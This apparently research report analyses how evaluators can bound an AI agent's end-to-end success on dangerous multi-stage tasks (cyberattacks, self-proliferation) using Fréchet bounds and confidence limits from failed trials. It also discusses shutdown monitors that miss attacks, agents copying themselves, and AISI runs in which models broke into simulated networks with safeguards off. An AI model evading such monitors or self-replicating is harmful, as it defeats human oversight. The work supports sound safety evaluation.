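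If evaluators know only the stage rates, the formulas already give the bounds. Linear programming becomes useful when they know more, such as how often two stages succeed together, because each additional fact adds a constraint. Boros points out that the number of unknowns grows exponentially. It doubles with every stage, so a task with 20 stages has more than a million.

The Fréchet inequalities are also called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. "Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds" usually means the version for distribution functions, after Wassily Hoeffding, who published on it in 1940. The lower bound is also named after Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, who in the 1930s published a series of inequalities for the probability that at least one event happens, using the probabilities of single events, then pairs, then triples. Boole's inequality is the first in that series.

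A common application of the lower bound is also named after Bonferroni. If five estimates must all be right with probability at least 95%, each can have a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most the sum of the five, or 5%, however the estimates depend on each other.

### Four stages at 0.1

For a task with four stages that each succeed with probability 0.1, the lower-bound formula gives 0.4 − 3 = −2.6. A probability can't be negative, so the lower bound is zero. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 0.0001, and the upper bound is 0.1.

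Suppose each of four stages would succeed in ten of 100 runs. If stage 1 would succeed only in runs 1 to 10, stage 2 only in runs 11 to 20, stage 3 only in runs 21 to 30, and stage 4 only in runs 31 to 40, no run passes even two stages, so none completes the task. This is the lower bound. If all four succeed in runs 1 to 10 and fail in the others, ten runs complete the task, which is the upper bound.

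The upper bound and the product rule imply different conditional rates. A run that has passed the first stage always passes the other three at the upper bound, but passes each of them only one time in ten under the product rule. The invented full runs in the earlier table have an end-to-end success rate a hundred times the product and a tenth of the upper bound.

The lower bound is positive only if the failure probabilities add up to less than one. When all stages are equally hard, each must succeed more than 75% of the time in a task with four stages, more than 90% with ten, and more than 95% with twenty. Because the lower bound can't exceed the true end-to-end probability, it must be zero or close to zero for a task that an agent almost never completes.

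The next table compares the bounds for four equally hard stages.

| Success probability of each stage | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound | Upper bound divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.656 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

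Dependence hardly matters when every stage is very reliable. For example, if four stages each succeed with probability 0.99, the probability of end-to-end success is between 0.96 and 0.99. Dependence matters more than the measured stage success rates if every stage is hard. When k stages have the same success probability p, the upper bound is p, which is 1/p^(k−1) times the product of the stage probabilities. For ten stages at 0.1, the upper bound is a billion times the product, because each stage after the first divides the product by ten and leaves the upper bound at 0.1.

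A similar calculation appears in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional work in online business software. If an agent passes each of 12 checkpoints independently with probability 0.95, it passes all of them with probability of about 0.54. If the dependence between checkpoints is unknown, that probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95.

The agents in that test had checkpoint scores of 23% to 44% but completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. A typical task has 10 to 20 checkpoints, and *SaaS-Bench* calls near-zero completion "a mathematical inevitability" at such pass rates. This is only true if the checkpoints are independent or close to it. An agent that passed every checkpoint in 44% of the tasks and none in the rest would also have a checkpoint score of 44%, but it would complete 44% of the tasks. The low completion rate therefore can't be derived from the checkpoint scores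 alone.

### Which bound is cautious

Which bound is cautious depends on the claim. A developer who argues that an agent cannot do a dangerous task should use the upper bound, because a higher success rate weakens the argument. If the agent passes each of four stages with probability 0.1 and there is no evidence about dependence, the developer can claim that the probability of end-to-end success is at most 0.1, but not that it is 0.0001. The lower bound of zero does not support the claim, because it is also zero for an agent that passes each of the four stages 75% of the time and might complete the whole task in three runs out of four.

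The lower bound is the cautious one to use when claiming that a system will work. Suppose that stopping a misbehaving agent requires a monitor to notice the problem, a person to read the alert in time, and a shutdown command to take effect. If these steps succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, those figures guarantee only a 0.4 probability of stopping the agent. The probability would reach the upper bound of 0.7 only if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

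The lower bound is also the cautious choice for the premises of a safety case. An inability argument might assume that the proxy tasks are good stand-ins, that the elicitation worked, and that the red team thought of the important strategies. If there are ten such premises, each with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gives about 0.60. With twenty premises at 0.95, the lower bound is zero. To guarantee a probability of 0.95 that all ten are true, the developer would need a probability of about 0.995 for each. These probabilities express confidence rather than frequency over repeated runs, but the same inequalities apply.

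One safety case may need both bounds. Suppose a developer claims that end-to-end success has a probability of at most 0.1, and that this limit depends on four premises, each true with probability 0.95. All four are true with a probability of at least 0.8. If any of them is false, the agent might succeed every time. The overall probability of success is then at most

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Most of this comes from doubt about the premises. Even if the agent had no chance of success when all four premises were true, the limit would still be 0.2.

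When harm occurs only if every safeguard fails, the cautious estimate of its probability is the upper bound on joint failure. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, the probability that both miss the same attack is between 0 and 10%. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 1%. A developer who claims 1% needs evidence that the attacks one monitor misses are no harder than average for the other.

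## Using the least likely stage to argue that a model lacks a capability

The weakest-link bound supports a short inability argument that relies on a single stage, which we can call stage j:

1. A run can complete the task only by passing stage j.
2. In the setting that worries the developer, a run passes stage j with probability at most ε.
3. Therefore, a run completes the task with probability at most ε.

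The conclusion follows from the premises however the stages depend on each other. The developer doesn't have to test the other stages, because the limit holds even if the agent always passes them. In the example with four stages at 0.1, an evaluator who has tested only stage 3 can claim a limit of 0.1, and testing the other three would not lower it. Stage j doesn't have to be the hardest stage, since an easier one gives a higher but still valid limit.

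*Odds Law* (2026) proves the same limit for chains of AI problem solvers, assuming the final result is correct only if every stage is correct. This assumption rules out "error masking", where a later stage repairs or hides an earlier mistake. Similarly, the argument here would not hold for an agent that could fail stage j and still finish the dangerous task.

### Routes around the stage

An agent may be able to finish without passing stage j, as happened on several of the tasks that Højmark and colleagues tested. If the developer can list all the routes, the weakest-link bound applies to each route separately. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one route works is no greater than the sum of these bounds:

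P(task completed) ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + m_R

Here R is the number of routes, and mᵢ is the smallest stage probability on route i. Three routes whose least likely stages have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 give a limit of 0.08. If all three routes also share a stage with probability 0.06, the limit falls to 0.06 because success requires that stage.

An agent that tries only one route per run can succeed more often than it would by always taking the best route, if it can tell in advance which route will work. Suppose route A would work in ten runs out of 100, and route B in ten others. An agent that picks a route at random completes about ten runs, while one that can tell which route will work completes 20. A developer who wants to use the largest term instead of the sum therefore needs evidence about how the agent chooses.

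The sum covers only the listed routes. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a simulated company network in which it had not deliberately planted any route to compromise. Two OpenAI models found ways to break in anyway. Nobody could have listed every stage of that task beforehand.

A developer can make a stage harder to avoid by defining it more broadly. To run a copy of itself, an agent must get access to some computer that can run the model, but it doesn't have to rent a server, since it could use one that somebody else has rented. But a broader stage can be completed in more ways, so its probability is higher, and evaluators have to test more of those ways before they can put an upper bound on it.

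### Prepared starts and the runs that get there

Evaluators usually measure the success rate of stage j from a prepared start. Let q be this prepared-start rate, r the share of full runs that get as far as stage j, and c the stage's conditional rate. A full run passes stage j with probability r × c, so q is a valid limit if

r × c ≤ q

The conditional rate can be much higher than the prepared-start rate without violating this condition. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.2, c can be as high as 0.5. In the invented table of full runs, the conditional rates at stages 2 to 4 were four or five times the prepared-start rate of 0.1, but r × c was only 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01.

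Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs would reach stage j, and that 100 of the 1,000 would pass it from the prepared start. If the runs that reach the stage are the most able ones, all 100 of these successes could be among the 200. The conditional rate would then be 0.5, compared with 0.1 from the prepared start, and 100 full runs would pass the stage, which is the most that selection of able runs can produce.

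The argument fails if the prepared start hinders the agent enough. If c were 0.8 in this example, 160 of the 1,000 full runs would pass stage j, and the claimed limit of 0.1 would be too low. In at least 60 of those runs, the agent would have passed from the state it had reached itself but failed from the prepared start. This could happen if the evaluators cleared notes that the agent took during the earlier stages and normally relies on.

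*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) similarly warns that, in chains of reasoning steps, a bound averaged over standalone inputs may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce. Its guarantee that a whole chain is correct requires a bound that holds from every correct state in which a stage can begin. The weakest-link argument requires less because r × c is an average over all full runs, so it allows the agent to do very well from a few states that it rarely reaches.

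If r is no larger than q, the condition holds for any c. But an evaluator who knows r can then use r itself as the limit, since a run that never reaches stage j cannot pass it. The prepared start therefore needs the most scrutiny when agents often reach the stage.

Full runs that stop before stage j provide no information about c. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. AISI cautioned that the model was not necessarily bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the office-network part of the exercise. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

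### The budget and the elicitation

The limit ε also depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the agent may use. An ε measured under a low token cap does not apply to an attacker who can use more. AISI usually caps each of its narrower cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. It estimates that six of these tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under that cap, and also solved the sixth every time without it. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that cap.

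*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. An agent that fails a stage a thousand times might pass it with a better prompt or better tools. This objection applies to every inability argument that relies on tests. Arguing from one stage may make the objection easier to answer, since the developer can concentrate fine-tuning and tool-building on that stage, but someone else might still find a method the developer missed.

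### Stages that someone else supplies

Suppose an agent passes four stages with probabilities 0.01, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The weakest-link bound is 0.01. If a person completes the first stage for the agent, the bound rises to 0.3. If the person also completes the second, the bound rises to 0.5, which is fifty times the original even though the agent has not improved.

Not every attacker can supply the hard stage. If somebody supplies it in a share h of runs, end-to-end success is at most ε + h, because a run gets past the stage only if the agent passes it or somebody supplies it. With ε = 0.01 and h = 0.05, the bound is 0.06, and the developer's estimate of how often somebody will help contributes five times as much to it as the test result.

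Attackers already divide the work this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025. The attacker used the developer's models for 80–90% of the effort, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. If the models could not have made those decisions, an upper bound on success based on that inability would have been correct for the models alone, but it would not have applied to the attack because people made the decisions.

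The help can also come from another model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used a different model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. Suppose one model passes the two stages of a task with probabilities 0.01 and 0.6, and another passes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.01. Each model has a weakest-link bound of 0.01, but if each does the stage it is more likely to pass, the bound for the pair is 0.6.

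AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that attacks on the institute's simulated networks begin after the attacker has gained initial access, so that stage is supplied. In an attack from outside, gaining access is also a stage, and it could be the least likely one. But a developer who argued from that stage would have to show that attackers could not get access by other means.

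By Clymer and colleagues' definition, an inability must hold "in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A stage is therefore a good basis for an inability argument only if getting help with that stage is also unrealistic.

### Repeated attempts and very small limits

If an attacker makes B complete attempts, each with a success probability of at most ε, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most B × ε. This follows from Boole's inequality, which doesn't require the attempts to be independent. With ε = 0.01 and 20 attempts, the bound is 0.2, close to the 0.18 that independent attempts would give if each succeeded with probability 0.01. With 100 or more attempts, the bound is at least 1, so it doesn't rule out any success probability.

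The formula requires that ε hold for later attempts too. An agent that keeps notes on why it failed may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. It may also be able to save its progress just before stage j and retry only that stage. Each retry then counts as another attempt, even though the agent has started the task only once.

These multipliers make it hard to reach the small probabilities that a safety case may need. Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment window, the period for which the safety case is valid. If attackers could make 1,000 attempts in that period, ε would have to be at most one in a million. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three million trials of stage j without a success, the same number as with full runs.

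Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point to a similar result in reliability engineering, from Bishop and Povyakalo's work on systems that fail only when every component fails. If component failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components has no advantage over testing the whole system. In this analogy, an agent's success at every stage corresponds to the failure of every component. Testing a single stage may still save the evaluator effort, because each trial is shorter than a full run.

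A very small ε therefore needs support from something other than trials. For example, if a stage requires the agent to guess a long encryption key, simple arithmetic shows that it will almost certainly fail. The claim that the stage is unavoidable is more likely to be wrong than the arithmetic, because the agent might find the key in a file.

### When no single stage is hard

Some agents pass most of the steps in a task but almost never complete all of them. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) cites a test of complete research projects, from finding data to writing the report. Even where agents completed about 70% of the steps on average, the best of them finished all the required steps in only 3% of projects. If every step had a success rate near 70%, the weakest-link bound would be about 0.7, more than twenty times the measured 3%.

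It is not always clear which stage is limiting an agent. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, the openly downloadable model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether a particular step was too hard for the model or the model could not keep a long plan going. Prepared starts could help separate these explanations. If the model often passed the next step from a prepared start, that step would not be a good basis for arguing that the model lacks the capability, even though full runs usually ended there.

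Two reports from February 2026 attributed the limits of AI attackers to difficulty sustaining long tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested agents on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises where the solver must find hidden text. The agents quickly solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that required long-horizon planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of stages. The systems lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

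Long-horizon planning is not a stage, so these findings only resemble a weakest-link argument. Planning has no milestone that marks its end and no prepared start from which to test it, so there is no ε to measure. The evidence is failures on long tasks, and it no longer supports a claim of inability once a model completes such tasks.

### Necessary steps in published templates

Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber inability argument includes a weakest-link step, although it uses score thresholds instead of probabilities. In their main example, the danger is that a model could help someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure at the level of a junior security professional. They propose two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. They consider these sets adequate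 if failure to exceed the threshold on *either* one implies that the danger is not a concern. They suggest that one could justify this by showing that the challenges resemble necessary steps of the attack.

A failure on one set is enough only if the attacker needs the model for both steps. An attacker who finds a known vulnerability in a public database doesn't need a model that can discover new ones, so a model that fails every discovery challenge but does well on exploitation could still be dangerous if they use it.

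The template includes no assumption about how discovery and exploitation depend on each other, and it needs none because it never multiplies the two scores. Its closest statement to one is a warning that "interaction effects" could make combined scores a poor guide to real-world capability. Goemans and colleagues decline to quantify the overall risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably. As future work, they propose giving each claim a probability and carrying these probabilities through the argument. A developer who did this would have to either justify multiplying the probabilities or use the Fréchet bounds.

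To deal with alternative routes, developers using the template should test at least the "easiest" ways of causing harm, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model cannot manage these, it probably cannot manage harder ones. This reasoning limits the probability of success by each route but not the total, so ten harder routes at 0.01 each could add up to 0.1. In one example, Goemans and colleagues explicitly assume that risks acceptable separately are also acceptable together. For new kinds of attack that nobody has listed, they rely on monitoring after release, and they acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds.

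Later work on safety cases has focused more on organizing claims and evidence than on calculating with them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes "capability-based" claims, such as that a model cannot perform some harmful task. It divides the supporting arguments into demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative types. None of these is specifically about dependence between sub-claims, so a developer could follow the classification and still multiply stage success rates without giving a reason.

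### How long the argument lasts

An agent may pass stage j more often after an update, so a limit that was correct for one version may be wrong for the next. AISI's results on The Last Ones show how fast this can happen. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), no public model had completed it in early 2026, although the best one completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. The paper also gives the July results below, which come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

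| Results published in 2026 | Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 1 of 10 |
| July | Strongest closed models | 6 or 7 of 10 |

With only ten runs each, the difference between three and six completions for Claude Mythos Preview could be due to chance. But three completions are enough to refute a small ε for any unavoidable step. If some step had a success probability of 0.01, the chance of three or more completions in ten independent runs would be at most about 1 in 9,000.

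The average number of completed steps did little to predict whether a model could finish the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and finished once. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 over ten runs in April. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. A model can stop halfway in most runs and still complete the attack in others.

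A developer could have answered in April that The Last Ones was too easy. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so avoiding detection might still have been the limiting stage in a real attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, while both scored 85% to 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If evasion were an unavoidable stage and these tasks represented it well, each model's end-to-end success rate could be at most about one half.

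AISI reported in December that GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, in every run that finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as an inability argument requires. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are compatible with a limit of 0.51 but could not have been predicted from it. GPT-6 Astra did better than a limit of 0.52 would allow, even if the count leaves out unfinished runs. AISI and Irregular used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a score on a general set of evasion tasks evidently does not limit success against a particular network. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

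As models improve, evaluators also run out of stages with low success rates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the software tasks used by METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans 12 hours, but the upper confidence limit was 60 hours.

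Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition in their sketch of a safety case. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know when the allowance has been exceeded, because the model can change without notice, as Lee and colleagues observe.

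Choosing the size of such an allowance means forecasting AI progress, and these forecasts have been too low. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

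## What a record of failed stage trials proves

The weakest-link argument requires an upper limit on the success probability of an unavoidable stage. Evaluators never know that probability exactly, so they must infer a limit from a record of trials. For a task that seems beyond the agent, this is often an all-failure record, in which no trial at any stage succeeded. Multiplying the observed success rates would give zero, which is far too confident after a few dozen trials. The limit the record supports depends on how the evaluators combine the stages and what they assume about dependence.

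### Forty failures in a published evaluation

Phuong and colleagues published a record of failed stage trials in 2024. They tested two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on tasks related to self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help. One task, "Implement paper", has four stages. Each model tried each stage ten times from a prepared start, without expert guidance, and failed all forty of its trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record in October 2026 at a confidence level of 97.5%, or an error rate of 1/40. Both models are long out of date, so this report uses the record to illustrate the arithmetic, not as evidence about current agents.

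For now, we assume that the trials are independent, that the evaluators fixed the number of trials in advance, and that every stage is unavoidable. We also assume that a full run is no more likely to pass a stage than a trial from that stage's prepared start.

Suppose the evaluators decided before testing to base their argument on stage 3. Ten failures then give an upper confidence bound of

1 − 40^(−1/10) ≈ 0.31

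By the weakest-link bound, end-to-end success is also at most 0.31. The thirty trials of the other stages don't affect this limit.

The limit would be wrong more often if the evaluators looked at the results first and then picked a stage with no successes. If every stage had a true success rate of 0.31, a given stage would fail all ten trials about 2.4% of the time, but at least one of the four would do so about 9% of the time. Evaluators who always picked such a stage and claimed the limit for it would therefore be wrong nearly four times as often as they had stated.

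The Bonferroni correction solves this by giving each of the four stages an error rate of 1/160, a quarter of the total. The limit for a stage chosen afterwards is then

1 − 160^(−1/10) ≈ 0.40

### Pooling the failures

The evaluators can get a much lower limit by making a claim about the smallest of the four success rates without saying which stage it belongs to. If the smallest rate exceeds some value ε, every rate does. Each of the forty trials then fails with probability less than 1 − ε, so the chance of forty failures is less than (1 − ε)^40. Setting this equal to 1/40 gives

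ε = 1 − 40^(−1/40) ≈ 0.088

An evaluator who claims, after forty failed stage trials, that the smallest stage success rate is at most 0.088 is wrong at most 2.5% of the time. The same limit applies to end-to-end success, which cannot exceed the smallest stage rate (the weakest-link bound). Forty failed full runs would also give this limit, by the formula for a single success rate.

No procedure with this error rate can give a smaller upper limit after the same record without an assumption about dependence. Suppose that all four stages have a success rate just under 0.088 and always succeed together. End-to-end success is then also just under 0.088, and the chance of forty failures is slightly more than one in forty. A procedure that gave a limit below this rate after forty failures would be wrong more often than its error rate allows.

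The pooled limit doesn't apply to each stage separately. If one stage had a success rate of 0.3 and the other three had a rate of zero, forty failures would still occur about 2.8% of the time. The evaluators can conclude that some stage is hard, but not which one. This makes the pooled argument harder to defend than one based on a single named stage, because the smallest rate could be due to a prepared start that hinders the agent at any of the stages. An evaluator who distrusts one of the prepared starts can leave that stage out, provided the choice doesn't depend on that stage's results. Thirty failures at the remaining three stages give a limit of 0.116.

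The pooled limit does not depend on how the trials are divided among the stages. It is 0.088 whether the evaluators run ten trials at each stage, 37 at one and one at each of the others, or all forty at a single stage chosen in advance. In the last case, they can also say which stage the limit applies to, and they need only one sound prepared start. Spreading the trials is still a sensible precaution if nobody knows which stages are hard, since a single chosen stage may turn out to be easy.

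Pooling also works when a few trials succeed. The evaluators can count successes across all stages and apply the usual upper bound for a single success rate, because a higher rate at any stage only makes successes more frequent. One success in forty trials raises the limit from 0.088 to 0.13. But if two of the four stages succeed every time and the other two never do, the pooled limit is 0.66, and the Bonferroni limit of 0.40 is tighter. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that evaluators who choose their acceptance rule after seeing the results need to recalculate its error rate. The same applies to choosing between these two limits after seeing the results.

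### The lower limit under history caps

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive a much smaller upper bound from the same forty failures. They assume history caps, which are limits on each stage's success probability that hold whatever happened in the earlier stages, and they use the success rates from prepared starts as the caps. The probability of end-to-end success in one run is then at most the product of the four rates.

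For rates p₁ to p₄, the chance of the record is

(1 − p₁)^10 × (1 − p₂)^10 × (1 − p₃)^10 × (1 − p₄)^10

The evaluators reject every combination of rates for which this chance is below 1/40. Among the combinations that remain, the product of the rates is largest when all four equal 0.088. This gives

0.088⁴ ≈ 0.00006

or about 1 in 16,600. The smallest of the four rates also reaches its largest value, 0.088, at this same combination. Both calculations therefore use the data in the same way until the last step, where one takes the smallest rate and the other multiplies all four. Multiplying gives a limit about 1,460 times lower, and only the assumption about dependence justifies it.

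Two hypothetical agents show why the trials can't provide that justification. The first passes each stage with probability 0.08, independently of the others. The second has a favorable property in 8% of runs and trials, and passes every stage when it has the property and none when it doesn't. Either agent produces forty failures with probability 0.92^40, or 3.6%, so no analysis of the forty results could distinguish them. But the first completes the task about once in 24,000 runs, and the second once in 12 or 13.

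More trials don't make the assumption less important. The limits below, again at 97.5% confidence, are for records in which each of four stages had the same number of trials and every trial failed.

| Failures at each stage | Limit with unknown dependence | Limit under history caps | Ratio of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | 1 in 1,240 | 209 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 1 in 16,600 | 1,460 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 1 in 242,000 | 10,900 |
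| 40 | 0.023 | 1 in 3.7 million | 84,500 |

When dependence is unknown, doubling the number of trials roughly halves the limit. Under history caps, going from 10 to 20 trials per stage lowers the limit by a factor of nearly 15. A developer who assumed the caps and kept testing would therefore get ever lower limits, but if a cap were false, the resulting error could also grow.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task exceeded 1 in 100. With history caps, the forty failures support a limit of 166 full runs if every attempt starts from the beginning. The limit is 185 single-stage tries if a failure always sends the agent back to the beginning, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress and retries only the stage it failed. Without history caps, the record doesn't support the 1-in-100 target even for one run, because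 the upper bound on that run's chance of success is 0.088.

### The same limit in software reliability

Engineers who test safety software faced this problem before AI evaluators did. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) considers systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Assessors normally test the whole system on simulated emergencies. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, they ran 5,000 simulations to support the claim, at 99% confidence, that the main protection system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies.

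Testing a whole system is sometimes impractical. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, a newer British station, testers could get the hardware for only one component at a time. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore derive a limit on the system's failure probability from separate component tests in which nothing failed. They assume the tests are independent, but not that the components fail independently. Programs written separately for the same purpose often fail on similar inputs, for example because they follow the same faulty specification.

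Their result uses cut sets. A cut set is a group of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. Add up the number of tests for the components in each cut set, and let N_min be the smallest of these totals. At error rate α, the limit is

P(system fails) ≤ ln(1/α) / N_min

or 1 if the right-hand side is greater than 1. Bishop and Povyakalo prove this by linear programming, but a counting argument is shorter:

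1. Let qᵢ be the failure probability of component i and nᵢ the number of tests it received. The chance that no test fails is (1 − q₁)^n₁ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ. Since 1 − q is never greater than e^(−q), this chance is at most e^(−(n₁q₁ + … + nₘqₘ)).
2. Any failure probabilities that the record doesn't rule out give it a chance of at least α. For these, n₁q₁ + … + nₘqₘ is at most ln(1/α).
3. Now imagine one real emergency. For every component that fails in it, add the number of tests that component received. The expected total is n₁q₁ + … + nₘqₘ.
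4. Whenever the system fails, every component in some cut set has failed, so the total is at least N_min. The expected total is therefore at least N_min × P(system fails).
5. Combining steps 2 and 4 gives N_min × P(system fails) ≤ ln(1/α), and dividing by N_min gives the limit.

Success and failure are reversed in the correspondence with agents. If each component is a backup for the others, the system fails only when all of them fail, just as an agent completes a task only when it passes every stage. A component failure therefore corresponds to a stage success, and a passed component test corresponds to a failed stage trial.

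The only cut set in the backup system contains all the components, so N_min for the four-stage task is the total number of trials, 40. The formula then gives ln(40)/40, or 0.092, which is slightly higher than 0.088 because of the approximation in step 1. Bishop and Povyakalo find that, for a system of backups, how testers divide the tests among the components makes no difference.

The formula also covers tasks with alternative routes. Each route corresponds to a cut set, because passing all its stages completes the task. Suppose an agent can finish by passing either stages 1 and 2 or stages 1 and 3. Ten failures at each stage give N_min = 20 and a limit of 0.18. If the evaluators instead run all thirty trials on stage 1, which both routes need, N_min is 30 and the limit is 0.12.

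For routes without a common stage, this approach gives a smaller limit than adding a separate limit for each route. With two routes and forty failures on each, N_min is 40, so the limit for the two together is still 0.092. Adding their separate limits of 0.088 would give about 0.18. That sum is unnecessarily high because the eighty failures make it implausible that both routes are near their separate limits at once.

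In *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) give a method for dividing the tests to maximise N_min. In an example with five components and about 20,000 tests, the method assigns 40% of the tests to a component whose failure alone would bring down the system, and none to a component that appears only in the largest cut set. This gives an N_min of 8,000, compared with 6,667 under a simpler plan from their earlier work. For an agent, the equivalent would be concentrating trials on any single step that would be enough to complete the task, and on stages shared by several short routes.

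### Independence between trials, stages and beliefs

People use the word "independence" for several assumptions about a record like this one. Independence between trials means the result of one trial doesn't change the probability of success in another. Independence between stages means passing one stage in a run doesn't change the probability of passing the next. Independence between beliefs means learning the success rate of one stage wouldn't change an evaluator's opinion about the rate of another.

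#### Between trials

The limits of 0.31, 0.40 and 0.088 hold only if the trials are independent. They might not be if, for instance, the evaluators ran every trial on a server with a blocked network connection. An agent that would normally succeed might then fail forty times for the same reason.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem with a model in which each test result can depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. In that case, a system that fails slightly more often than 1 time in 10,000 has an almost 0.9999 chance of passing all its tests, however many there are. If the forty agent trials were linked this closely, they would count as a single trial, and the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.975.

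Weaker dependence between trials can also make a long run of failures much more likely. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of trials overall, but has an 80% chance of succeeding again right after a success. In Salako and Zhao's model, the chance that it fails forty trials in a row is about 11%. If the trials were independent, the chance would be about 0.013%.

Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. They calculate the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As the system passes more tests, this confidence first rises, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of passes could also come from an unreliable system with strongly correlated tests. The tests might be too easy, or the testers' method of detecting failures might not work. For an agent's failed trials, the equivalents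 are a test setup that makes success impossible and a grader that doesn't recognize success.

A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds cases where a record with some failures justifies more confidence in a system than a record with none. An occasional success in an agent test could similarly be reassuring, since it would show that the setup allows success and the grader can detect it. Evaluators who have only failures can check this by running a known solution through the same setup.

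The assumption is easier to defend when the system starts afresh each time. Bishop and Povyakalo consider it reasonable for reactor protection software, because operators reset the software after each shutdown. Evaluators can likewise give an agent a clean environment for every trial, but this doesn't help if the environment has a fault.

#### Between stages

Independent trials are no evidence that the stages within a run are independent. The second invented agent passes all four stages or none in a given run, yet its separate trials are independent because each one is a fresh draw of the agent's hidden property. The evaluators can therefore multiply the failure probabilities of the forty trials to get the chance of the record, but to multiply the success probabilities of four stages in one run, they need to know how the stages depend on each other.

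#### Between beliefs

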